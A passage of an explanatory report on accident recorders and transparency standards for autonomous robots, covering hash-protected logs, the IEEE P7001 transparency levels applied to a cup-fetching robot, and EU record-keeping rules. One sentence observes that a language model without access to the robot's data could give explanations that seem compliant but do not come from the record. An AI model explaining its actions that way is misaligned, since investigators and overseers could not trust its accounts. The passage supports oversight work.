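The hashes don't protect against any of these errors, because they cover the recorded messages and not the sentences that a program or a language model derives from them. They also can't show that a message was true. The recorder computes a hash after the sensor has produced its reading, so a reflection from a glass door gets a valid hash, as would each of the ten false demand readings. A matching hash proves that a message has not changed since the recorder stored its hash. This rules out that somebody rewrote the log after the accident, but the owner of the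 recorder could still have supplied false data from the start.

### What standards and laws require

IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticises the recorders in driverless cars because their data showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has published a standard meant to improve this. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which defines levels of transparency for five groups of people. These are the levels for accident investigators, with examples from the cup errand added:

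| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide | On the cup errand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that captures the situation around the robot for playback | A video of the corridor |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | The request for the cup, the 0.6 m reading, the wheel movements |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions | "Navigation aborted" |
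| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | "Three replanning attempts failed" |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A timeline of the errand |

Each level includes those below it, so in the glass door example, a log at any level would contain the level 1 video, the only item likely to show what the robot had really met. Only level 4 includes reasons. Winfield and colleagues consider that level demanding because a logger would need access to internal processes that are normally inaccessible in robots.

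In one of their examples, a company designs a cleaning robot for hospitals and settles for level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. That is understandable, but the cup robot also has few behaviours, and its log would be much less useful without the failed replanning attempts.

A system can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for just one of the five groups, and a manual is enough to reach it for users. The levels for each group are independent, so a robot could have a "why did you just do that?" function, which is level 3 for users, without any log for investigators. The draft requires the information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive, but it doesn't require the answer to come from a record. A language model without access to the robot's data could therefore seem to qualify until somebody checked what it said.

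The working group also discussed whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation of it. Some worried that a system may introduce errors when it interprets its own log. Providing both would reduce that risk, since an investigator could check one against the other. IEEE (2022) published the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 and lists it as active.

European Union law also imposes record-keeping duties, which take effect in stages. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records are meant to help identify risks and monitor how a system operates, and the article includes no general duty to log the reasons for decisions. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, goes further for machines whose behaviour can evolve by itself and that work with some autonomy. They must be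 able to record data about the safety-related decisions of their safety software, and the data must remain available for a year. However, the data serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the safety requirements.
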